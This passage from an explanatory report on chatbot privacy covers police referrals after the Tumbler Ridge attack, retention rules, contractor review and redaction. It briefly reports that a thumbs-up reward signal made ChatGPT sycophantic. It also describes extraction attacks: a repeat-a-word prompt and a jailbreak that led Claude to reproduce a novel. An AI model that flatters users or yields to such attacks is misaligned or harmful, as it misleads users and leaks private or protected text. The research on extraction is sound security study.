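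O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the new criteria to "several months ago", so it probably began before the attack. Under looser rules, some users OpenAI had already reviewed and banned might now qualify for referral. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported on 5 March that Solomon had asked Altman to have OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year. Solomon said that Altman had agreed. BetaKit asked OpenAI to confirm this for *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, and a spokesperson described the talks but did not specifically confirm that point.

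OpenAI also changed its public wording. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat to the police. In April 2026 it wrote "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The newer wording is closer to a commitment, but OpenAI still decides what counts as imminent and credible. Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

The Canadian government's main response is the *Safe Social Media Act* (Bill C-34), which it introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot operators to have measures for intervening in crises. According to *Bill C-34*, a briefing by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, operators would also have to describe any procedure they have for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they use it.

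The bill would not require a company to report a dangerous user. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that this part of the bill would require companies to publish their policies and statistics. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* says a new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. The regulator could also seek penalties for breaches of the act of up to 20 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December 2026, when MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the minister had cited Tumbler Ridge to defend it.

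### How far outsiders can check

After the attack, the office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and how its applications had interacted with the attacker. The office says OpenAI did not comply. It opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

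The commissioner's inquiry covers the failure to call the police, how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, and whether those responses could influence behaviour. If the court upholds the order, a public body could compare OpenAI's account with the company's internal documents.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for January to June 2026, including 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse material, which the law treats separately. It does not list how many users OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative for threatening violence, how many of those reports proved justified, or how many flagged cases its reviewers dismissed. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell how many more referrals the 2026 criteria have led to.

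### What investigators can piece together

OpenAI's investigators can search for a person's accounts as well as review individual flags. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they found the second account from a name in the news. O'Leary does not explain how they made the match, but they could have used the account details or metadata that OpenAI collects.

After learning of a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six in April 2025, OpenAI identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to the police. WCTV, a local television station, later obtained the suspect's conversations from a state's attorney's office and compared them with the official police timeline. One question, about operating a shotgun, came three minutes before the first shots, Mother Jones reports. Earlier conversations included suicidal thoughts and a question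 about when the student union would be busiest.

Once investigators know whose account to open, they can use the stored messages and timestamps to reconstruct a plan almost minute by minute. Before an attack, they have no name to search for, so software has to pick out the account from hundreds of millions. The company that found the second Tumbler Ridge account after the shooting had not detected it in the preceding months.

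Banned users often return. One threat-assessment specialist described a person who got around a ban, used a chatbot to write threatening material and sent it to the victims through at least ten email accounts. A ban may also stop the provider from monitoring someone it has just judged dangerous. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by leaving the person to use another chatbot.

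### For and against human review

The main argument for human review is that software often misses the context that shows whether a violent sentence is harmless or alarming. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent. Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review that it may detect abuse less accurately. A person can recognise a novel, a history essay or a bad joke and close the case before the user loses their account.

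Correcting false flags reduces users' privacy, because reviewers have to read the harmless conversations too. In the hypothetical service from the previous section, two classifiers left about 186 flagged conversations, and reviewers would read about 100 harmless ones to clear the people who wrote them. Limits on access reduce the number of employees who can read these conversations and make misuse easier to trace, but they don't make the reading less intrusive.

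Wrongful reports to the police are a more serious danger. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 flagged conversations about violence in a year, and ten of the users intend to attack someone. The figures below are invented, but they show what can happen as the criteria for calling the police loosen.

| Hypothetical criteria | Dangerous users reported (of 10) | Harmless users reported (of 9,990) | Reports that are right |
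|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict: 0.2% of harmless users reported | 6 | about 20 | 23% |
| Looser: 1% reported | 8 | about 100 | 7% |
| Loosest: 3% reported | 9 | about 300 | 3% |

Moving from the strictest criteria to the loosest would catch three more dangerous people and send the police to about 280 more harmless ones. People may disagree about whether that is acceptable, depending on whether they think mainly of the victims or of armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis. The real figures could be much better or worse, and OpenAI has published no data that would replace these.

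Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often failed to respond properly to reports they did receive. He still believes AI companies should be liable if their products encourage people to cause harm.

Specialists in threat assessment reply that many attacks follow a failure to share information. A teacher, a relative and a colleague may each know one worrying fact, but none of them knows enough to act. One specialist in American law enforcement described organisations that document a concern, discuss it and then "talk themselves out of it" because they fear reporting someone wrongly. The problem is worse for a chatbot company, which knows little about the user beyond what they type. The company may also be the only one to see the warning, because the public can't read and report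 a private chat as it can a social media post.

Threat-assessment teams, which combine mental health and law enforcement expertise, could also look into such a warning. They gather information from several sources before deciding how to intervene. A referral to such a team could be less frightening than a police visit and better informed than a decision by a reviewer in San Francisco. It would still give a private conversation to strangers, and the team would need the authority to collect information beyond that conversation.

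Human review may also discourage people from asking for help. Someone with violent thoughts they do not want to act on has good reason to talk about them, but may stay silent if they expect the transcript to reach the police. OpenAI partly accepts this reasoning, since it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. Applying the same rule to threats against others would leave potential victims unprotected, so the company refers those threats when the danger is imminent and credible. The anger in August 2025 suggests that many users dislike having their conversations read, but it does not show how many people now keep quiet or whether they are dangerous.

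Critics also disagree about how much discretion the companies should have. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. Marple thinks Tumbler Ridge exposed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026) agrees that, in hindsight, reporting would have been better than a ban, but opposes a general demand that companies disclose more to the police. Geist would first require companies to publish their safety policies in full, and would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

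Geist's proposal is more cautious, because a duty to report would encourage companies to protect themselves by sending the police every doubtful case. But a published policy would not show whether OpenAI's reviewers applied the threshold correctly in June 2025. To check that, an outsider such as a court or a privacy commissioner would have to see the flagged conversations and the internal discussion about them, so even more people would read the user's messages.

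## What is stored, and for how long

A reviewer, an investigator or a court can read only what the provider has kept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok's developer xAI (now called SpaceXAI) all promise to erase a deleted chat within 30 days, but each lists exceptions. A provider may also hold copies of the chat for safety, feedback or quality review, and can keep them for years after the user deletes the original.

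### Where the copies are

Suppose someone uploads a medical letter to a chatbot, asks what it means and clicks thumbs-down on a poor answer. Later, they ask a question about overdoses that triggers a classifier. Depending on the provider, parts of this conversation could end up in the chat history, a file library, backups, an abuse monitoring log, a record of classifier scores, a feedback record and a sample for human reviewers.

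When a user deletes a conversation, ChatGPT and Claude immediately remove it from the chat history the user can see. OpenAI and Anthropic then have up to 30 days to erase the text from their storage systems. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it.

An uploaded file, such as a medical letter, may need to be deleted separately from the chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete files saved to Library or Space, which store files for later use. If someone uploads files as knowledge for a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, those files remain until that person deletes the GPT.

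Deleting a file doesn't remove it from existing backups, so a copy remains until those backups expire. For Library files in business workspaces, OpenAI allows up to 30 additional days for this to happen. Meta's general terms allow up to 90 days to delete content from active systems and up to 90 more to remove it from backups, according to *Content Deletion Retention Exceptions*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Deleted content could therefore take about six months to disappear.

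If the user asked Claude the question about overdoses, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep the flagged chat's prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Nobody can reconstruct the conversation from a score, but if the score is still linked to the account, it shows that software once suspected the user of a certain kind of abuse, even after the text has been deleted.

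Clicking thumbs-down creates another record. Anthropic keeps feedback and associated data for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

Google also keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years. It disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which makes it harder for reviewers to identify the author. The user can then no longer delete them, because clearing the account's history only affects chats still connected to it. A disconnected chat can still identify its author if it includes a name or an unusual combination of details.

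Some chatbots also store conclusions drawn from earlier chats. If a Copilot user turns off personalisation based on past chats, Microsoft deletes these conclusions after 30 days. It can restore them if the user turns the setting back on within 30 days of the deletion.

Other companies may have copies too. Deleting a Gemini conversation doesn't delete data that Gemini has already passed to a connected app. DeepSeek warns that web crawlers may collect conversations that users share through a public link.

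### Consumer chatbots compared

The table lists the retention periods in the providers' terms. A dash means that the terms give no separate period, not that the provider promises immediate deletion.

| Product, source and date | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Flagged chats | Chats seen by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed for security, no maximum | — |
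| Claude Free, Pro and Max (Anthropic, undated) | Until the user deletes them | Within 30 days | — | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | — |
| Gemini (Google, October 2026) | 18 months by default | — | 72 hours | Longer if needed to prevent abuse, no maximum | Up to 3 years |
| Grok (xAI, May 2025) | Until the user deletes them | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Longer if needed for safety, no maximum | — |
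| DeepSeek (DeepSeek, February 2026) | As long as the account exists | — | — | As long as needed to deal with the breach | — |
| Copilot, app from before 18 August 2026 (Microsoft) | 18 months by default | — | — | — | — |
| Copilot, newer app (Microsoft, October 2026) | Kept, no period given | — | — | — | — |
| Meta AI (Meta's general terms, via ConductAtlas, undated; temporary chats, May 2026) | No fixed period | Up to 90 days, plus 90 for backups | Deleted by default when the session ends | Longer for safety investigations, no maximum | — |

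Gemini and the older Copilot app delete old conversations automatically. Gemini users can change the default of 18 months to three or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok users have to delete their own chats, so someone who never does may build up years of questions about their health, work and family.

Copilot's 18-month period may no longer apply to many users. Microsoft released a new version of the app on 18 August 2026, and on the privacy page for that version it says only that Copilot keeps earlier conversations so that users can return to them. For the older app, Microsoft allows trained experts and outside research organisations to review some conversations, but it doesn't specify how long it keeps the reviewed copies.

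DeepSeek's terms are the vaguest. The company keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and longer if it needs the data to deal with a breach of its rules. Users can delete their chat history in the settings, but the policy sets no deadline for erasing it from the servers, which are in China.

Meta gives no fixed period either. It decides "on a case-by-case basis" how long it needs to keep the data it collects about how people use the Meta AI app. The 90-day limits in the table come from terms that cover Meta's services generally.

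The promises to delete chats within 30 days have exceptions. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer for security or legal reasons, and until 26 September 2025 a court order required it to preserve deleted chats. xAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lets the company keep deleted data when needed for legal, compliance or safety purposes. Neither company's promise covers conversations it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account.

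Many of these details appear only on help pages. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that the details that matter most in practice are often missing from the privacy policy. A user who reads that policy carefully may not learn how long the provider keeps a flagged or reviewed chat. Christakis also recommends that providers stop linking storage to the training setting. Anthropic, for example, keeps de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training.

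### Temporary chats

Temporary chats, called incognito chats in Claude and private chats in Grok, don't appear in the user's history, but most providers still keep a copy for a while.

OpenAI may keep a temporary ChatGPT chat for as long as an ordinary chat that the user deletes right after finishing it. If the user saves the temporary chat, OpenAI applies its ordinary retention rules and the account's training setting.

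Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours to protect its service and users, for example in case a system fails. The model uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its replies. The 72-hour limit also applies to all new chats if the user turns off Keep activity, the setting that saves conversations to the account.

A user can lengthen this period unintentionally. If Keep activity is off and the user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them, and can keep the reviewed material for up to three years. Someone who complains about a recipe could therefore cause Google to keep a conversation about their divorce from the same morning. Human reviewers may also read temporary chats for safety, and Google's notice doesn't exempt these chats from the three-year period.

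Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude. It deletes incognito chats from business accounts within 30 days unless it has flagged them for breaking its rules. Its retention article for consumers doesn't give a separate period for incognito chats.

Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* claims that nobody, including Meta, can read Incognito Chat conversations. The model processes them in a protected part of Meta's servers that the company's engineers and logging systems can't access, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. If the system works as described, Meta's staff have no readable copy to open later. Other providers' temporary modes hide the chat from the user's own history, but the company can still read its copy.

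A temporary chat in a workplace app may also leave a trace for the employer. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot's Temporary Chat* (2025), a guide for administrators, reports that temporary conversations in the work version of Copilot disappear from the user's view but still create audit records.

### A flagged Claude chat, deleted on day 1

Suppose a novelist with a Claude Pro account asks for help with a poisoning scene, and a classifier flags the chat on day 1. The novelist clicks thumbs-down on the answer and deletes the conversation the same day. The table shows what Anthropic may still hold, assuming each retention period starts on day 1, though Anthropic doesn't specify when the periods for flagged content start.

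| Day | Ordinary copy | Text kept because of the flag | Classifier scores | Feedback record |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gone from the history, may remain in storage | May remain | May remain | Remains |
| 31 | Erased | May remain | May remain | Remains |
| 365 | Erased | May remain | May remain | Remains |
| 1,000 | Erased | Erased | May remain | Remains |

Two years is 730 days, so the text that Anthropic kept because of the flag should be gone well before day 1,000. The scores could last until about day 2,555, and without the thumbs-down, only they would be left on day 1,000. The feedback record lasts until about day 1,825, and if it includes the exchange that the novelist complained about, part of the text will also still exist on day 1,000.

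Anthropic doesn't explicitly say that it can keep a flagged chat for two years after the user deletes it. But it reserves the right "in all cases" to keep chats as necessary to combat breaches of its usage policy, so it is safer to assume that deletion doesn't remove the flagged copy. The article also lists exceptions for legal requirements and disputes, which could extend any of these periods.

The two-year period starts with an automated flag, and Anthropic doesn't promise to erase the text sooner if a reviewer decides the flag was wrong. In the hypothetical service described earlier, more than half of the flagged conversations were harmless even after a second classifier checked them, and the novelist's poisoning scene could be one of those.

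On Gemini, by contrast, if a reviewer had read the scene, Google could still have the full text on day 1,000, because it can keep reviewed chats for up to three years. The copy would no longer be connected to the novelist's account. Anthropic's maximum for flagged text is shorter, but it doesn't promise to disconnect the text from the account during that time.

### Business accounts

In a business account, the organisation may decide how long to keep conversations. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu control this for their members, as OpenAI explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller organisations, each user decided. On all three plans, OpenAI removed deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them.

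Administrators may have a limited choice of retention period. OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory gives a minimum of 90 days for workspaces. In Enterprise workspaces, however, certain files that nobody has saved to Library can expire after 48 hours, whatever the retention setting for chats.

Anthropic applies different rules to its business chat products and its API. As of June 2026, it kept Claude for Work conversations until the user deleted them, and then had 30 days to erase them from its storage systems. On the API, the 30 days started when Anthropic received the prompt or generated the output, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Most API content was therefore deleted automatically, but customers could keep documents longer by storing them with the Files API.

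Anthropic's longest retention periods were the same for business accounts as for consumer accounts. It could keep flagged content for up to two years and scores for up to seven years, and it kept feedback for five years.

### Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention

OpenAI can keep its abuse monitoring log for API customers beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can keep their content out of the log with either Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR).

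Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps content out of the log, but the customer can still use features that store data, such as saved responses. ZDR also keeps content out of the log, and it turns off saved responses in OpenAI's two main text interfaces, Chat Completions and the newer Responses. If a developer's software asks OpenAI to store a response, OpenAI ignores the request.

OpenAI has to approve customers before they can use either option, and they have to accept additional requirements. They also become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules, and for any moderation or reporting the law requires of them. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Canada, Japan or most other regions outside the United States need one of the two arrangements, so some may apply mainly for that reason.

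An approved organisation can set the controls separately for each project. A hospital could use ZDR for software that summarises patient records and the default log for its public website. OpenAI may therefore still log some messages from a company that "has ZDR".

The table shows what OpenAI stores for some common uses, as of November 2026.

| Use of the API | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | Zero data retention |
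|---|---|---|---|
| Text through Responses | Log up to 30 days, saved response at least 30 days | Saved response at least 30 days | No log content or saved response |
| Stored conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Uploaded files | Log up to 30 days, file until deleted or expired | File until deleted or expired | File until deleted or expired |
| Image that may show child sexual abuse | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |

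The middle column assumes that the developer leaves the storage setting for Responses at its default, which is on. Even under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI stores responses for a month, separately from the abuse monitoring log, unless the developer turns this setting off.

Besides file uploads and batches, the features that still store content under zero data retention (ZDR) include searchable document collections and fine-tuning, which means training a version of a model on the customer's examples. If a company with ZDR uploads customer emails for fine-tuning, OpenAI keeps them until the company deletes them. In the older Assistants interface, OpenAI takes another 30 days to remove stored objects after a customer deletes them, and it indefinitely keeps any that nobody deletes.

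Even features that qualify for ZDR may store some data briefly. OpenAI keeps audio outputs for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue. If a program submits a long task and collects the answer later, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes. It may also cache the numbers the model computed from a prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them when the next request starts with the same text. This cache is encrypted, stays on the machine that ran the model and lasts no more than 24 hours.

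In June 2025 OpenAI told customers with zero data retention (ZDR) that "we never retain the prompts you send or the answers we return". Its current documentation lists exceptions, which are short-lived or limited to particular features, but a customer with strict confidentiality duties would have to check each one. If the model uses an outside tool, that tool's operator also receives data and keeps it under its own rules.

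Unlike the other exceptions, the one for suspected child sexual abuse material can't be avoided by choosing another feature. American law requires online services to report apparent material of this kind once they know about it. If OpenAI deleted a flagged image immediately, nobody could check whether the classifier was right, and a mistake could lead to a report about an innocent customer. Because the exception covers images that the classifier flags, OpenAI may also keep harmless pictures, such as a photo of a child that a parent sent to a doctor.

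Zero data retention (ZDR) limits storage but does not stop automated screening. Software can score a prompt and block the answer while the text is in the server's working memory, without saving the text afterwards. OpenAI promises to leave content out of the log, but it makes no equivalent promise about classifier results, which it treats as metadata derived from that content.

Not storing text still protects users. The court order that forced OpenAI to preserve deleted chats didn't affect text sent under ZDR, because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve. But providers can exclude particular models from these arrangements. OpenAI reserves the right to do so after notifying affected customers in writing. Axios reported in *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) that Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, despite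 its ZDR agreements with several companies.

### Microsoft's version

Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI has almost the same name as OpenAI's arrangement. It is meant for organisations that have very sensitive data or conclude they have no right to let Microsoft store and read their prompts. A law firm bound by client confidentiality might be in the second group. Customers must apply with a form and meet additional eligibility criteria.

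By default, OpenAI logs the use of nearly all API features, whether or not a classifier has flagged anything, while Microsoft, as of November 2025, sampled only content that its software had flagged or linked to a pattern of abuse.

Under modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft stops human review and OpenAI removes the customer's content from a log that would otherwise cover most of their traffic, but both companies still run their classifiers.

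Customers who opt out of human review also have to investigate abuse warnings themselves. Microsoft still notifies them when its software detects possible abuse, but no Microsoft employee has read the text to check whether the software is right. Customers have to respond in time to avoid losing access to the service.

### Checking what a provider has deleted

Outsiders can sometimes measure what an app sends, even if they can't see what the provider keeps. In July 2026, Axios reported on a test in which Grok Build, SpaceXAI's programming tool, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task required. A retention period covers everything the provider receives, including data the task didn't require.

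Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, responded by promising to delete all the data that users had uploaded until then. Customers can repeat the upload test by recording the traffic from their own computers, but they have no similar way to check the deletion, which happens on SpaceXAI's servers. Christakis' comparison of the five chatbots has the same limit because it relies on what the providers have published and doesn't audit how they handle the data internally.

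## How conversations become training data

Providers keep chats partly to train models on them. A company selects chats, removes names and other identifiers, has people or models rate the answers, and uses the results to adjust a model's weights. Not every chat goes through all of these steps, but people may read the text at some of them.

### From a chat to a training example

When someone with a personal ChatGPT account pastes in an angry resignation letter and asks for a politer version, OpenAI may train on the letter, the reply and any attached files if the account's setting allows it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company keeps "certain data" from users' interactions and takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets before using them. The document gives no criteria for selecting chats, so the user can't tell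 how likely the letter is to be selected.

A selected chat can become an example for fine-tuning. A reviewer might approve the chatbot's reply or write a better one. A program then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to give that kind of reply to similar requests.

It is easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers also collect preferences. A person, or another model that follows written criteria, picks the better of two versions of the letter. These choices train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score, r. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

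P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If version A scores 2 and version B scores 1, the reward model predicts that reviewers will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. If a reviewer picks B instead, training narrows the gap between the scores. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resignation letter can influence the chatbot in this way even if the chatbot never trains on the text.

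Providers can also use people's ratings to train their models. In a 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their feedback probably helped make ChatGPT more agreeable for everyone.

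### Project Lily

OpenAI gets some of its ratings from contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that the company was hiring hundreds of them to read ChatGPT conversations and critique the replies. The contractors could see whole conversations, including sensitive personal information.

This is quality review, so a conversation doesn't need to be flagged. A contractor can read a request for a packed-lunch recipe as well as a worrying message.

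Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that reviewers checked whether the reply answered the prompt and looked for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and stock AI phrasing. The guidelines allowed ChatGPT to write that it had found information, but not that it knew what an experience was like or that it enjoyed something "as a chef". Reviewers flagged obvious factual mistakes but did not otherwise grade accuracy. They worked separately from the teams that look for threats and signs of self-harm. The job paid more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another.

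The contractors did not see usernames. But according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the user's memories (details ChatGPT has saved from earlier chats) could appear above the prompt. It sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and where in the world they might live. Someone who asked only about a resignation letter could therefore also reveal a hobby or a health problem they had mentioned months earlier. A reviewer who happened to be a colleague or neighbour might recognise them.

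OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the reviewers, using a model called Privacy Filter. It acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, and Tech Times UK reports that this is a particular problem in shorter conversations. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article was published.

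OpenAI discloses on its consumer data help page, as of December 2026, that it may send "select portions of content" to service providers for data annotation, which means labelling or rating it. The company says that it logs all access to user content and trains authorised staff in privacy and security beforehand. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want someone to review. But the page does not mention how many people review content, and a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

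The later news articles rely on 404 Media's reporting, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a count of how many conversations the contractors read. OpenAI's own comments confirm the main claim, that the contractors read real prompts. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at other companies review what they say were millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

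Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to 404 Media. Constantin reports that Anthropic does this for users who have the training setting on, after removing account identifiers. Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

Opting out of training should keep a ChatGPT user's new conversations away from Lily's reviewers, though not from people who read chats for other reasons. Rating an answer may still make the conversation available for training.

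### What automatic redaction catches and misses

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model anyone can download, in April 2026 and says it uses a fine-tuned version internally. The filter looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

The software processes a text in one pass and computes the probability of each of 33 labels for every token. One label means "nothing private". The other 32 combine the eight categories with four positions, which show whether the token begins, continues or ends a private item, or is a whole item by itself. The software then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes it less likely to mask only half of a phone number. It can then replace each item with a placeholder such as "private person".

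In OpenAI's sample email, the filter masks the names of the sender and recipient, an email address, a phone number and a project file number. It also masks a product's launch date, even though this identifies nobody. The business details remain readable, which is useful for training but may help someone work out who wrote the email.

On PII-Masking-300k, a set of artificial texts with labelled personal information, the filter caught 98 per cent of the private tokens. The model card, a technical document on the filter's design and tests, includes harder cases (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI generated about 3,560 English examples to measure how much the filter depends on context. Some contained only the private item, such as a phone number, while others had a clue before or after it, such as "this is my home landline number". The table shows the percentage of private information the filter caught.

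| Type of information | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Password or other secret | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

The filter can usually recognise an email address by its form, without the surrounding words. It missed about two-thirds of phone numbers that appeared without context, since these could be almost any number. It missed most postal addresses even when the text identified them as addresses. Another table in the model card gives 95.6 per cent, rather than 86.3, for the same number of English examples with the clue first, and the card does not explain the difference.

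Filtering is also harder when a detail is far from the text that explains it. In one test, the writer said that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. The filter missed the number more often as the gap grew. People often write this way in long chats, where they explain something once and refer back to it.

A small error rate adds up over a long conversation. If a filter catches each identifier with probability r, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n identifiers is

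P(at least one missed) = 1 − rⁿ

If a filter has a 98 per cent chance of removing each identifier, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one gets through in a conversation containing ten. With 50 identifiers, the chance is about 64 per cent.

An outside test had a similar result, although not on chats. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examined software for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide on charges without seeing information that could reveal a person's race. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6 per cent of the sampled cases. The researchers were comparing it with a tool they had developed for this task, and OpenAI's internal version may do better. Another benchmark, *RedactionBench* (2026), found that the filter's performance varied widely by document type.

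Fine-tuning can greatly improve the filter. On artificial medical and legal questions, the released version caught 79.5 per cent of the private tokens. After OpenAI trained it on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, it caught 96 per cent. OpenAI's model card has no equivalent figures for the version that processes ChatGPT conversations, so the released model's results are only a rough guide to what Lily's reviewers see.

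Even if the filter scored perfectly, some people would still be identifiable. For example, "I run the only bakery in the village and I'm being treated for alcoholism" contains no name, phone number or street address, but it could identify the writer. By design, the filter often keeps context that it does not strongly connect to a person. OpenAI describes it as one component of a broader privacy system and warns that it is "not an anonymization tool".

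### What changes in the weights

A model's weights determine how likely it is to produce each possible next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are largely random. If the next word in the training text is "right" and the model has given it a probability of only 2 per cent, the program computes how a small change to each weight would affect that probability, and moves the weights in the direction that raises it:

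new weight = old weight − η × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

The error is large when the model gives the correct word a low probability. The fraction is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and η is a small number that limits the size of each step. The program repeats this across a vast amount of text, and each example slightly changes many of the same weights. Training on the resignation letter might make the model very slightly better at refusing politely, spelling "notice period" and laying out letters, but no single weight stores the letter.

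Deleting the chat later therefore removes it from a database but doesn't undo its effect on the model's weights. To remove the letter's influence completely, the company would have to go back to a version of the model that hadn't been trained on the letter and repeat the later training without it. Researchers have developed methods that require less computation, known as machine unlearning, but these generally only approximate that result.

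Anthropic says that if a user deletes a Claude chat, the company won't use it to train future models, but the data will remain in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. For example, if a training run that includes a chat starts in February and the user deletes the chat in March, the model released from that run in June will still have been trained on the deleted chat.

### When a model repeats its training text

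OpenAI says its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has studied a subject and can explain it without reciting the textbook. The weights don't contain a folder of documents, but a model can memorise a passage, meaning its weights make each successive word so likely that, given the right opening, it reproduces the rest.

Long exact copies are strong evidence of memorisation, because a model is unlikely to produce them unless it gives each correct token a very high probability. At 99 per cent per token, it has about a 61 per cent chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly (0.99⁵⁰). At 50 per cent per token, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion.

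Researchers have extracted copies of training text from commercial chatbots. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced text from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and some of the output included real people's contact details.

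Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested newer models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 about 70 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 per cent, but only after the researchers used a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 produced 4 per cent before it refused to continue. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's comparison to a teacher who doesn't recite.

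Both studies measured text from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which relies heavily on published material. Neither measured user chats. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) that models memorise more of a text when it appears more often in the training data, and that larger models memorise more. A famous novel may appear many times, whole or in quotations, while a private conversation normally appears once. OpenAI also removes duplicates it finds, to reduce the risk that its models repeat the text, and trains its models to refuse requests for private information about people.

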